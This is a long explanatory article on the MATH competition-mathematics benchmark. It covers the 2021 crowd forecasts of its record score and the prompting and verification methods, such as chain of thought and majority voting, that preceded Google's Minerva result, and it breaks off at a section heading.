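# Minerva's 2022 result on the MATH benchmark and the forecasts it overturned

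## The MATH benchmark and what models could do in 2021

In March 2021 researchers, most of them at the University of California, Berkeley, released MATH, a test of problems from high-school mathematics competitions. The best AI model they tried answered 6.9% of them correctly. That summer, paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted that the highest publicly reported score would rise to 12.7% by 30 June 2022. On that day Google announced Minerva, a language model that scored 50.3%, close to what the same forecasters expected for 2025.

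By 1 January 2025, the record on MATH had risen to 94.8%. Barnett's *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, closed at that figure. A guess of 12.7% looked sensible in 2021 because of what the test contained and how little anyone had yet measured with it.

### Language models in brief

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from everything that comes before it. These pieces, called tokens, are short words, fragments of longer words or symbols. By repeatedly predicting a token and adding it to the text, the model can write whole pages. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, has up to 1.5 billion parameters, and its successor GPT-3, released in 2020, has up to 175 billion.

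In pretraining, the model is trained to predict the next token in a very large body of general text. Fine-tuning then updates the model's parameters further by training it on examples of the task, here competition problems with their answers. With a few-shot prompt, the user places a few solved examples before the new problem, and the model continues the text in the same pattern without any change to its parameters.

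### The problems and the grading

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) aimed to test problem solving rather than calculation. Earlier collections of mathematics questions for language models consisted largely of routine exercises, such as dividing one long number by another or sorting a short list, and large models could already do most of these. Competition problems usually require more than the standard school method. The solver has to find an approach among many and then carry out several steps in sequence.

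The 12,500 problems come from decades of American contests, including the AMC 10, the AMC 12 and the AIME. The researchers used 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing. Each problem belongs to one of seven subjects: prealgebra, algebra, intermediate algebra, number theory, counting and probability, geometry, and precalculus. Each also has a difficulty level from 1 to 5, relative to its subject. The opening questions of the AMC 8, a contest for younger pupils, are often level 1, while AIME problems are level 5. If a problem needs a diagram, the dataset includes it as drawing code, which a text-only model can read. Every problem comes with a full worked solution.

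In one of the easier examples, Tom owns six marbles. Three are yellow and look exactly alike, and the others are red, green and blue. The task is to count the distinct pairs he could pick. He can pick two yellow marbles in one way and two marbles of different colours in six ways, so the answer is 7.

In the dataset, this answer appears inside a formatting command, `\boxed{7}`. A grading program compares the stored answer with the one the model puts in its own box, and gives a point for a match and no partial credit. Since the same quantity can be written in several ways, Hendrycks and colleagues gave the program a list of equivalences. It treats 1/2 and 0.5 as the same number, ignores spaces, accepts an answer with or without its units, and allows the factors of a polynomial in any order. They removed other ambiguities in the dataset itself, for instance by writing every probability as a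 simplified fraction. A computer can therefore grade the whole test without human judges or multiple-choice options.

However, the program does not check the reasoning. One problem asks for the minimum of (a² + b²)/(a − b), where a > b > 0 and ab = 8. GPT-2 produced a series of inequalities that do not follow from one another, but its final answer, 8, was correct. A MATH score therefore counts correct final answers, some of which may come from nonsensical solutions.

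Hendrycks and colleagues drew 20 test problems at random and gave six university students an hour to solve them without a calculator. A student who does not like mathematics got 8 right, one who was indifferent to it got 13, and two who like it got 14 and 15. A student who had qualified several times for the USAMO, the national olympiad, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad each got 18. The medallist's two errors were in arithmetic. The sample is limited, since all six studied computer science, four had co-written the paper, and a single problem moves a score by five percentage points. The results still show that the test is hard for capable adults, and Planned Obsolescence, a blog about the future of AI, later judged that most people with a college education would solve well under half of it.

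### The first scores

Mathematics makes up a small fraction of the text online, so the researchers suspected that models lacked the basics. To teach these, they built a second, much larger collection, the Auxiliary Mathematics Problems and Solutions (AMPS). It contains more than 100,000 exercises with worked solutions from Khan Academy, a free teaching site, ranging from elementary addition to multivariable calculus. The researchers also generated about 5 million problems using 100 scripts in the mathematical software Mathematica, 37 of which also write out the steps. They trained the GPT-2 models on AMPS first, then fine-tuned them on the MATH training problems.

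GPT-3 could not be trained the same way. OpenAI offered it only through an online service, which did not allow training on anything as large as AMPS and allowed fine-tuning only up to the 13-billion-parameter version. The largest GPT-3 was therefore tested on MATH with only a few-shot prompt of eight problems and their answers.

| Model | Parameters | Preparation | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
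| GPT-2 | 0.1 billion | AMPS, then fine-tuning | 5.4% |
| GPT-2 | 0.3 billion | AMPS, then fine-tuning | 6.2% |
| GPT-2 | 0.7 billion | AMPS, then fine-tuning | 6.4% |
| GPT-2 | 1.5 billion | AMPS, then fine-tuning | 6.9% |
| BART-Large | 0.4 billion | AMPS, then fine-tuning | 4.9% |
| GPT-3 | 13 billion | few-shot prompt | 3.0% |
| GPT-3 | 13 billion | fine-tuning only | 5.6% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | few-shot prompt | 5.2% |

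BART-Large, a model with a different internal design, was also tested to check whether the GPT architecture was holding the scores down. It did slightly worse than the smallest GPT-2. Problems that were harder for people were also harder for the models. The best GPT-2 solved around 15% of level 1 problems and around 4% of level 5 problems. Its confidence was a poor guide to whether it was right. It often gave its answers a probability close to 100%, and when a correct and an incorrect answer were picked at random, the correct one had the higher confidence only 68.8% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

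Within each family in the table, the models were prepared the same way, and the larger one always did better. The largest GPT-3 scored below a GPT-2 with less than a thousandth of its parameters, but those two models were prepared differently, so their scores don't show that size was useless. Nobody in 2021 measured the largest model with the best preparation.

The paper's estimates of the value of AMPS also call for caution. Hendrycks and colleagues equated its benefit with that of a 130-fold increase in parameters, because the smallest GPT-2 scored 5.4% after training on AMPS and a fine-tuned 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored 5.2% without it. That comparison involves two model families, and the paper's table gives the GPT-3 score as 5.6%, which would put the small model slightly behind. The researchers also tried adding about 3 gigabytes of questions and answers from Math StackExchange,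 a site where people discuss mathematics in ordinary prose. The 0.3-billion-parameter GPT-2 then scored 6.0% instead of 6.2%, and they concluded that AMPS was more useful than varied real-world text. But the difference is only about ten answers out of 5,000 test problems. At this level of accuracy, each score has a standard error of about a third of a percentage point, so the experiment was too imprecise to show whether the added text slightly helped or slightly hurt.

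### Writing out the working

People work through hard problems on paper before they commit to an answer, and there was reason to hope that the same would help language models. A model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so it can do very little computation if the first thing it writes must be the answer. Intermediate steps let it do more and build on results it has already written down.

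Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned their models on two kinds of examples. Half followed the problem with "Final Answer" and the answer alone, and the other half with "Full Solution" and the complete working. The same model could do either, depending on the cue at the end of the prompt. When they asked the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 for full solutions instead of the answer alone, its accuracy fell from 6.9% to 5.3%. They suspected a snowball effect, in which the model makes an early mistake and then builds on it.

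Other experiments in the paper also suggest that the model was weak at producing steps, since it benefited somewhat from steps that people had written. Fine-tuning on answers alone, without worked solutions, lowered the same GPT-2's score to 6.3%. In another test, the researchers gave the 0.7-billion-parameter version part of the correct solution as a hint. Even when given everything but the final answer, it got about 40% right, although many of these answers follow almost immediately from the last line.

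The paper reports this result for only a single small model, although to a reader in 2021 it suggested that writing out reasoning would not help for the time being. The few-shot prompts for GPT-3 contained answers without solutions, because eight worked solutions took up too much space, and the researchers capped the output at 20 tokens, which is too short for any real working. The study therefore did not test written-out reasoning on its only model with 175 billion parameters. Chain-of-thought prompting, which puts worked solutions in the prompt so that the model writes its steps before its answer, had not yet been introduced. The researchers wrote that once models were no longer thrown off by their own text, the solutions in the dataset could teach them to use such steps and score higher.

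### Forty per cent at 10³⁵ parameters

Hendrycks and colleagues calculated that, if the trend held, a model would need around 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40% on MATH, the score of the student who did not like mathematics. The largest model they tested had fewer than 10¹² parameters.

The calculation assumes a log-linear trend, in which every tenfold increase in parameters adds the same number of percentage points. For a model with N parameters,

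accuracy = a + b · log₁₀ N

where the scores of existing models fix a and b. The paper gives the result without the working, but the smallest and the largest GPT-2 are enough to reproduce it. Accuracy rose from 5.4% to 6.9% while the parameters grew fifteenfold, and log₁₀ 15 is about 1.18, so b is 1.5 divided by 1.18, or roughly 1.3 points per tenfold increase. From 6.9% to 40% is a further 33.1 points, which takes about 26 more tenfold increases. Starting from 1.5 billion, that leads to about 10³⁵.

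The line is fitted to models that differ in size by little more than a factor of ten, then extended by another 26 factors of ten. Its slope depends on a difference of 1.5 points, or about 75 of the 5,000 test problems. Other equally defensible choices give very different results. GPT-3's two few-shot scores, 3.0% at 13 billion parameters and 5.2% at 175 billion, imply a steeper slope, and the same method then gives about 10²⁹ parameters. A straight line in accuracy is also questionable, because accuracy cannot go below 0% or above 100%. A common remedy is to draw the line in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p) for an accuracy p, where a step from 5% to 10% is larger than a step from 50% to 55%. With the two GPT-2 scores, this gives about 10¹⁹ parameters, sixteen orders of magnitude fewer than the straight line in accuracy gives.

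All of these figures are far beyond what a laboratory could build, so whichever curve is used, making the 2021 models bigger and changing nothing else would not bring them to 40%. But the calculation assumes the same kind of training text in the same proportions, the same fine-tuning, and a model that answers immediately, in a single attempt. It does not predict when progress might come by other means, and the researchers did not claim that it did. They presented it as a reason to look for new algorithms, because making models bigger was then working on most other text-based tests but not on MATH. Elsewhere in the paper, they projected that larger models would soon match people on LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning.

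### One paper and a handful of models

Readers at the time took the low scores as the main news. Within days of the paper's release, Clark (2021) called the benchmark "unbeatable" in the headline of *Import AI 240*, an issue of his AI research newsletter, and listed it among areas where "just scaling things up doesn't help". He meant this as praise, because models had already mastered one language test after another and he thought they were "a long, long way" from solving this one. But Jacob Steinhardt, one of the paper's authors, recalled in 2022 that at least one person had told his group the dataset was pointless because it was too far beyond what models could do. He had been somewhat worried about that himself.

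Both reactions were based on the same limited evidence. One research group had published scores for seven models from three families, with a few variations in how it prepared them, and every overall score without hints was between 3.0% and 6.9%. When Steinhardt's group commissioned the Hypermind forecasts that August, the highest published score was still the 6.9% from March. The forecasters could see how accuracy varied with model size, but they had no history of MATH scores to help them judge how fast accuracy would change.

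## The 2021 forecasting contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt and his research group at Berkeley opened a contest to predict AI progress on four benchmarks. Hypermind ran it under the name "Arising Intelligence" and accepted entries until the end of September. For each benchmark, participants predicted the highest published score as of 30 June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025.

Steinhardt later confirmed that Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, paid for the forecasts. He guessed that without its support he would have used Good Judgment, a firm that works with superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong measured record on earlier questions. Open Philanthropy's *Hypermind — AI Forecasting* lists a $147,180 contract with the platform from March 2021. The date and purpose fit this contest, but the entry does not name it, so the contract may also have covered other work.

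| Benchmark | Task | Forecast for June 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | competition mathematics | 12.7% |
| MMLU | multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to professional level | 57.1% |
| Something Something v2 | recognising what happens in a video | 73.0% |
| CIFAR-10, robust accuracy | classifying small images that an adversary has altered to fool the model | 70.4% |

Two further questions were about computing power. One was how the largest machine-learning experiments in the United States and China would compare, and the other was how fast the computing power used in the largest experiments would grow.

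Between 60 and 70 people took part. Steinhardt described Hypermind's forecasters as professionals who look up how often similar things have happened before, extend trends, compare expert opinions and think about what might surprise them. But Eli Lifland, a forecaster who entered the contest and published his predictions, understood the questions to be open to anyone. Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023) at one point calls the Hypermind participants superforecasters. If Lifland was right about who could enter, that label fits at most some of them.

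### What counted as a score on MATH

Steinhardt's *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* (2022) reproduces the rules for MATH from a later set of Metaculus questions, which were meant to resolve the same way as Hypermind's. The answer for each year was the highest accuracy any eligible model had achieved by 30 June. Developers could train the model however they liked as long as they did not use the test problems, so both fine-tuning on the 7,500 training problems and few-shot prompting alone were allowed. The MMLU rules were stricter and excluded any model trained specifically on that dataset.

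The contest also allowed a model to write out its working before it answered, which Hendrycks and colleagues called using "scratch space". Doing this had lowered GPT-2's score, but a forecaster had to consider whether somebody would find a way to make it help within a year.

A result counted if it appeared in a paper on arXiv, the site where researchers post papers before peer review, or at a major machine-learning conference. An official announcement by a company's laboratory also counted. The developer did not have to release the model. Steinhardt would decide unclear cases.

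Under these rules, forecasters were predicting the best published score on MATH, which then stood at 6.9%. The record would rise only if someone built a better system, tested it on MATH and reported the score before the deadline. A laboratory might have a model that could do much better and never test it. But the record could not fall, and one success by a well-funded group would raise it however many other attempts failed.

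The wording set no limit on how many solutions a model could write before submitting one, and it did not mention calculators or other software. In 2023, readers of *AI Forecasting Two Years In* disagreed about whether a model that ran computer code could count. One reader, who had helped collect the human scores on MATH, argued that it could not, because the people tested had worked without calculators and a short program can solve many AIME problems by trying a thousand possible answers.

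### Prizes and scoring

Each of the six questions had a $5,000 prize pool covering all four dates, for a total of $30,000. Steinhardt calculated that the average participant could expect about $80 per benchmark, or $20 per date. But the later dates had larger prizes. According to Lifland, the total for all questions rose from $3,000 for 2022 to $12,000 for 2025. If the six questions shared each year's money equally, the prize pool for the June 2022 MATH forecast was $500, or roughly $8 per participant.

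Hypermind typically pays its forecasters by a proper scoring rule. Under such a rule, people get the best expected score by stating the probabilities they really believe. A simple example is the quadratic rule. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 70% chance of happening and reports a probability q. Her penalty is (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it does not, so she expects a penalty of

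0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q².

Her expected penalty is smallest, at 0.21, when q is 0.7. It rises to 0.30 if she exaggerates and reports 100%, and to 0.25 if she hedges and reports 50%. Similar rules for quantities such as a benchmark score reward forecasters for placing a lot of probability near the true result and penalize them for being confident about the wrong range.

Contestants had less reason to explain their forecasts because they were competing for a fixed sum, and an argument that helped a rival could cost its author money. Lifland found very little discussion on the question pages and blamed the prize pool. He linked to his own reasoning with each forecast, partly to encourage others to do the same.

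### How participants entered a forecast

For each date, participants submitted a probability distribution showing how likely they thought each possible score was. The median of a distribution is the score that the participant thought the actual result was equally likely to exceed or fall below. A 90% credible interval is a range that the participant thought had a 90% chance of containing the result. Hypermind combined the entries into a crowd forecast, and the 12.7% for June 2022 comes from Hypermind's dashboard.

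Lifland complained that the entry form was too rigid. It capped the standard deviation, a measure of how widely a distribution spreads, and the cap varied from question to question for no reason he could see. On one of the computing questions, he could not find a way to enter both a somewhat lower centre and a longer upper tail. He asked readers to look mainly at his medians, because he would have made all his distributions substantially wider. In a 2023 comment on *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, another participant recalled that the previous year's form capped the width and that Hypermind plotted the current values on screen.

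A forecaster might have thought that the MATH record would probably rise slowly to 10% or 15%, but that there was a one-in-ten chance of a breakthrough to 40% or more. The probability distribution for that belief has two humps with a gap between them. Metaculus lets people enter such a distribution by adding two components with different weights. Hypermind's form did not, so a participant who wanted to allow for a breakthrough had to stretch a single hump, within the limit set by the cap.

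### What the crowd predicted

The crowd's median forecast for MATH was 12.7% for June 2022, 21% for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025. Steinhardt published the last three figures in August 2021, while the contest was still open, so they may have shifted a little before it closed. For 2025 he gave a confidence range of about 40% to 60%, and he warned that the limits of the entry form might have made it artificially narrow.

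These forecasts looked too low after June 2022, but in August 2021 they surprised Steinhardt, who had commissioned them. He had expected MATH to remain hard for AI in the near future. He thought that most people would score below 50%, and wrote that he would be "pretty impressed" by a system that solved more than half of the problems. He would be far more impressed by a score of 80%, which the crowd's trend seemed to reach by about 2028. "This still just seems wild to me," he wrote, adding that he was curious how the forecasters had reasoned. Because of the forecasts, he expected faster AI progress over the next four years than he had before.

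Steinhardt suspected that the typical machine-learning researcher expected even less progress than he did. Some of his students thought he was much more optimistic than their field, though he would have called himself only somewhat more optimistic. Nobody had collected researchers' predictions in advance, so his suspicion remains an impression.

The evidence available in 2021 partly supports his surprise. At the GPT-2 models' rate of about 1.3 percentage points per tenfold increase in parameters, a model would need around 50 trillion parameters to reach 12.7%, some 300 times as many as the largest GPT-3. The crowd expected this score within eleven months. Its median forecast for 2025 was well above 40%, a score that Hendrycks and colleagues had calculated would require 10³⁵ parameters. A forecaster who extended the trend in model size would have predicted almost no change by June 2022. The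 crowd must have expected better methods, better training data or much larger gains from size, but it is impossible to tell which from its forecasts.

### The forecast in log-odds

The forecast has the record rising by 5.8 percentage points by June 2022, then by 8.3, 10 and 21 points over the next three years. Judging by these gains, Steinhardt wrote that the crowd was predicting accelerating progress. But percentage points are a poor measure of pace when a score starts near zero, because a weak model is close to solving far fewer problems than a middling one. Accuracy on a test often follows an S-shaped curve, which is steep in the middle and flat near 0% and 100%.

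Log-odds, the logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p), straighten this curve. At 50% the odds are 1, so the log-odds are 0. They are negative below 50% and positive above it. Doubling the odds raises the log-odds by ln 2, or about 0.69, whether the model started at 5% or at 50%.

| Date | Accuracy | Odds | Log-odds | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 (published record) | 6.9% | 0.07 | −2.60 | – |
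| June 2022 (median forecast) | 12.7% | 0.15 | −1.93 | 0.67 |
| June 2023 (median forecast) | 21% | 0.27 | −1.32 | 0.60 |
| June 2024 (median forecast) | 31% | 0.45 | −0.80 | 0.52 |
| June 2025 (median forecast) | 52% | 1.08 | 0.08 | 0.88 |

The rises in the last column come from unrounded values. The first rise covers only ten and a half months and is equivalent to about 0.77 a year, so the yearly rate stays between 0.5 and 0.9 throughout. It averages 0.69 over the whole period, which means the crowd's median forecasts imply that the odds of a correct answer double about once a year.

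A straight line in log-odds from August 2021 to June 2025 passes through 12%, 21%, 35% and 52% on the four dates, and the crowd's medians are all within four points of it. Most of the apparent acceleration therefore reflects steady progress along the lower half of an S-shaped curve, although the medians rise fastest in the last year in both percentage points and log-odds. If the line continued, it would reach 80% around the middle of 2027, a little before Steinhardt's rough date of 2028.

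This calculation uses the published medians, and there is no record of any participant using log-odds. Smooth medians also do not prove that anyone expected smooth progress, because the combined forecast could rise gradually even if each participant expected one sudden leap but they disagreed about its date and size.

Such disagreement should have produced very wide intervals, but the interval for 2025 was narrow. At the rate of progress the crowd predicted, a score of 40% in June 2025 would be about eight months behind schedule, and 60% would be less than six months ahead. Taken literally, the range implies that forecasters in 2021 could predict the timing of the next four years of research to within a few months. The form capped the width of intervals, which may partly explain the narrow range, so the medians are a better guide to what the crowd believed than the intervals.

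### Lifland and Samotsvety

Lifland predicted slower progress than the crowd on every question about speed. In the notes he published with his forecasts, he shared Steinhardt's scepticism about how far MATH scores would rise by 2025, because the dataset seemed extremely challenging and the best score so far was 6.9%. He was also more pessimistic than the crowd about MMLU, though by a smaller margin. The computing power used in the largest experiments was then doubling every three and a half months, and he doubted that companies could keep increasing their spending fast enough to sustain that trend.

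Lifland also disagreed with Steinhardt about how much the contest should change anyone's mind. Since anybody could apparently enter, he saw no strong reason for Steinhardt to replace his own, slower expectations with the crowd's. The advice was reasonable given what Lifland knew, but it would have moved Steinhardt further from the eventual result.

Lifland said afterwards that his forecast for MATH in June 2022 had not used the maximum standard deviation the form allowed, but that he would probably have given more weight to high scores if he could have combined several components in one distribution. Even then, he thought it 90% likely that Minerva's 50.3% would have been above his 95th percentile.

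Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group he chose for its good track record and particular interest in AI, for a second forecast of the MATH record in 2026. Hypermind's participants shared twice that amount for all four MATH dates. Samotsvety entered its forecast in Elicit, a tool that did not constrain the shape or width of the distribution.

Steinhardt later reported that Minerva's score fell at around the 75th percentile of that forecast. Samotsvety had thus given about a 75% chance that the record would still be at or below 50.3% in 2026. Its median must have been below 50.3%, whereas the Hypermind crowd's median was 52% for 2025. In log-odds, Samotsvety's median implies a pace of less than 0.55 a year, compared with the crowd's 0.69. Steinhardt gave only this percentile, not the group's reasons, so it is unclear whether its members considered a sudden jump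 and thought it unlikely, or expected slow progress for some other reason.

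## Methods published between the forecast and the result

Hypermind stopped taking entries at the end of September 2021. Over the next eight months, researchers at OpenAI and Google published several ways to get more correct answers from a language model, and Google announced a model three times the size of GPT-3. Nearly all of their experiments used problems easier than those in MATH.

### GSM8K and trained verifiers

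In October 2021 a team at OpenAI released GSM8K, a set of 8,500 primary-school word problems, about 1,000 of them for testing. In one, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people. The solver works out that she baked 8 dozen cookies, that 8 dozen is 96, and that each person gets 6. No problem takes more than eight such steps. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) explained in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* that they wanted a test on which they could see progress, and they thought MATH was too hard for that with the models of the day.

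After fine-tuning, the 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 solved only about 35% of the GSM8K test problems. A model that writes a solution token by token cannot go back and correct a mistake, so one slip often ruined the whole answer. The team therefore trained a second model, the verifier, to score solutions. They generated 100 solutions to each training problem, labeled each solution by whether its final answer was correct, and trained the verifier to predict the label. On the test, GPT-3 generated 100 solutions to each problem, and the one with the highest verifier score became its answer.

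Using a verifier to choose among GPT-3's attempts at each problem raised its score to 55%. A 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier slightly outperformed the fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model without one, so the verifier improved accuracy about as much as a thirtyfold increase in model size. The smaller model's accuracy rose up to about 400 attempts per problem and then fell, probably because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier mistakenly rates highly.

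In the same paper, when Cobbe and colleagues trained the 6-billion-parameter model to give only the final answer, without the working, its accuracy fell from 20.6% to 5.2%. Seven months earlier, by contrast, writing out full solutions had lowered the score of GPT-2, a model a quarter of the size, on the much harder problems in MATH.

Cobbe and colleagues also extended the trend in model size to estimate that fine-tuning alone would need 10¹⁶ parameters to reach 80% on GSM8K. Like the figure of 10³⁵ for MATH, this estimate assumed that only model size would change. Two years later, *TinyGSM* (2023) described a model with 1.3 billion parameters that scored 81.5%. Its developers fine-tuned it on problems and Python solutions written by a larger model, and used a verifier to choose among its answers.

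### Scratchpads

These models, called Transformers, do a fixed amount of computation per token because they produce each token in one pass through a fixed number of layers. In December 2021, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues published a simple way around this limit in *Show Your Work*. They let the model write intermediate results into the text, in a space they called a scratchpad, before giving the answer.

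To answer 29 + 57 directly, a model must account for the 1 carried from 9 + 7 before it writes the first digit, 8. In a sum of two eight-digit numbers, a carry can pass from the last column to the first, and a model that answers directly has to compute that whole chain in a single pass. With a scratchpad, the model first writes that 9 + 7 gives 6 and carries 1, then that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8. Each line needs only a small calculation, and the carry stays in the text, where the model can use it to write the next line.

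Nye and colleagues fine-tuned models on sums of up to eight digits. Above a certain size, the models with scratchpads learned to add and could also solve some sums of nine and ten digits. Models of every size failed on the longer sums without scratchpads. The method also worked with a few-shot prompt alone. A 137-billion-parameter model's accuracy at evaluating polynomials, such as −7x² + 7x + 5 at x = 1, rose from 8.8% to 20.1% when the four examples in the prompt included the working.

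However, a scratchpad only helps a model that can write the steps reliably. When the team fine-tuned a model on just 374 programming tasks and asked it to predict what the programs would output, it got 5% right by tracing each program line by line and 10% right by answering directly. The scratchpad's format was also fixed, so somebody had to design the steps for each kind of task. Five of the paper's authors later worked on Minerva.

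### Chain-of-thought prompting

In January 2022 another Google group, Wei, Wang and colleagues, showed in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* that ordinary prose could serve the same purpose, with no special format and no training. They wrote eight short worked examples and put them in the prompt. In one, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each, and the question is how many he has now. An ordinary few-shot prompt would give only the answer, 11. In the chain-of-thought version, the answer comes after an explanation that 2 cans of 3 balls make 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11.

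The new problem follows the examples in the prompt. A cafeteria had 23 apples, used 20 for lunch and bought 6 more. When the examples gave only answers, the model wrote 27. When they included working, the model wrote out its own: 23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9, so the answer is 9. Without working, it had to get from the question to the answer in one pass. Writing out the steps gave it a pass for every token of working, and the sum 3 + 6 was already in the text when it wrote 9.

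Extra computation alone does not explain the gain. Wei and colleagues also prompted models to write a row of dots before the answer, one for each character in the equation the problem required. This gave the model extra passes but no intermediate results, and accuracy stayed about the same as with no working. It also stayed about the same when the explanation came after the answer, and prompting for only an equation helped little on GSM8K. The models did better when they wrote useful intermediate results in words before answering. They had not been trained to use dots, so the test does not rule out that a model could learn to benefit from them.

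The researchers also read the working for some GSM8K answers from LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters. Of 50 correct answers, 48 had sound reasoning and two were right by chance. Of 50 wrong answers, 46% had working that was correct except for a minor flaw, such as an arithmetic slip or one missing step.

### Why small models did not benefit

Chain-of-thought prompting improved results only in models with around 100 billion parameters or more, and it worsened the results of most models below 10 billion. The smaller models wrote fluent reasoning that did not make sense. They were weak at arithmetic, often failed to apply a pattern from the examples to new names and numbers, and sometimes repeated themselves without reaching an answer.

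Modest improvements in these skills can have a large effect because errors compound over several steps. Suppose a problem takes five steps and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. It solves the whole problem with probability p⁵, which is 3% if p is 0.5, 33% if p is 0.8, and 77% if p is 0.95. A model that gets half its steps wrong may therefore do better by guessing the answer directly, while a more reliable model gains a lot from working it out. This is only a rough picture, because real errors are not independent and some can be corrected by luck.

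Wei and colleagues examined 45 errors made by a 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM, a Google model family. They attributed 20 to misunderstanding the problem and 18 to a single missing step. The 540-billion-parameter version fixed many errors of both kinds, but it was also trained with more computation, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

The threshold applies to prompting, where a few examples have to bring out an ability the model already has. Fine-tuning can teach the steps to much smaller models, as the experiments with GSM8K and long addition had shown.

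### Majority voting

A chain of thought can go wrong at any step, and neither it nor a scratchpad checks that each step follows from the last, as *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) also notes. In March 2022, *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) proposed a remedy that needed no verifier. The method, called self-consistency, samples many solutions with some randomness, ignores the working and submits the most common final answer. It replaces greedy decoding, which produces a single solution by always choosing the most probable next token. Self-consistency is a majority vote in which the winner needs more votes than any other answer, but not more than half.

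Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem 30% of the time, and its other solutions are spread over fourteen different wrong answers, each with a probability of 5%. In 40 samples, the right answer gets 12 votes on average and each wrong answer gets 2. The right answer wins the vote about 98% of the time. With 100 samples, the vote fails less than once in 10,000 tries.

Majority voting picks the answer that the model gives most often, so it helps only when that answer is correct. In the MATH problem about Tom's marbles, a solver who forgets that the three yellow marbles are identical counts 15 pairs instead of 7. Suppose the model answers 15 in 40% of its solutions and 7 in 30%, with the rest scattered. Over 40 samples, the expected vote is 16 to 12 for the wrong answer. The right answer wins only about 22% of the time, compared with 30% for a single sample. With 400 samples, it wins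 less than 1% of the time.

This answer can differ from the one that greedy decoding produces. If r stands for a line of reasoning and a for a final answer, the probability of the answer is

P(a) = Σ P(r, a),

added up over every line of reasoning that leads to it. Greedy decoding follows one path and may miss an answer that many less probable paths share. Wang and colleagues expected correct solutions to agree more often than incorrect ones, because there are many ways to make a mistake and they usually lead to different numbers.

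Wang and colleagues also tried weighting solutions by the probability the model assigned to them. After adjusting for solution length, this gave 74.1% on GSM8K with PaLM, compared with 74.4% for a simple count. The model assigned similar probabilities to correct and incorrect solutions, so the weights added nothing. Cobbe and colleagues had already used a vote among the solutions their verifier ranked highest, but Wang and colleagues showed that counting alone produced large gains.

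### PaLM

Google announced PaLM, a general-purpose language model, on 4 April 2022. The largest version has 540 billion parameters, and Google trained it on 780 billion tokens of web pages, books, Wikipedia, news, social media and computer code. PaLM processes every number digit by digit, which may have helped with arithmetic, while other models often treat several digits as one token.

Narang and Chowdhery (2022) reported in *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)* that PaLM 540B solved 58% of GSM8K with eight worked examples in the prompt. This was slightly above GPT-3's 55%, which had required 7,500 training problems, a verifier and a calculator, and close to the 60% average for children aged 9 to 12. Wang and colleagues give 56.5% for the same model with greedy decoding. Their figure may be lower because it was measured without a calculator.

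According to Wei and colleagues, chain-of-thought prompting more than doubled PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K, so the model must have solved fewer than 29% of the problems when the prompt's examples gave only answers. Voting over 40 sampled answers then raised the score from 56.5% to 74.4%.

| System | Method | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 175 billion | fine-tuning | 35% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | fine-tuning, verifier and calculator | 55% |
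| PaLM, 540 billion | chain-of-thought prompt | 56.5% |
| PaLM, 540 billion | chain-of-thought prompt, vote over 40 samples | 74.4% |

Wang and colleagues observed that voting helped larger models more. It added 3.2 percentage points for the 20-billion-parameter UL2, 10.6 for LaMDA and 17.9 for PaLM. But these models started from very different scores of 4.1%, 17.1% and 56.5%. Voting multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.8 for UL2, 1.9 for LaMDA and 2.2 for PaLM. Measured this way, the benefit still grows with size, but much less than it does in percentage points.

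### Solving MATH problems with programs

One group published results on MATH problems during this period, with scores far above 6.9%. In *A Neural Network Solves, Explains, and Generates University Math Problems*, Drori, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used Codex, an OpenAI model trained on text and then on computer code. Codex wrote a Python program for each problem, and a computer ran it to get the answer. They first posted the paper in December 2021 and reported a score of 81.1% in their revision of 1 June 2022.

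A program can make a competition problem much easier. One question in the sample asks how many four-digit numbers are divisible by 11 and have digits that add up to 9. A person might use the rule that a number is divisible by 11 only if its alternating digit sum is a multiple of 11. When the digits add up to 9, the alternating sum must be an odd number between -9 and 9, which can't be a multiple of 11, so no such number exists. A program can instead check all 9,000 four-digit numbers.

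*Limits of an AI program for solving college math problems* (2022) makes a similar objection to the group's results on university courses, arguing that the algebra software SymPy solved the problems, not the neural network. This is fair as to the calculation, but Codex still had to turn a problem in English into a correct program, which is a substantial part of the task.

The test itself also had problems. Drori and colleagues used 90 MATH questions, 15 from each of six subjects, and left out geometry and any question with an image. Codex solved 72.2% on the first try, without examples. When a program gave the wrong answer, the researchers added up to five similar solved problems to the prompt, one at a time, and tried again. They needed the answer key to know which programs were wrong, so the last nine points came from help that a model would not have in a real test.

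The 72.2% does not depend on those retries. Its standard error is nearly five points, so the small sample cannot explain the gap between it and 6.9%. Most of the gap must come from a stronger model and its use of software. Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), who introduced Minerva in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, considered the results hard to compare with their own because of how the questions were chosen and reformatted.

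### Why the MATH record did not move

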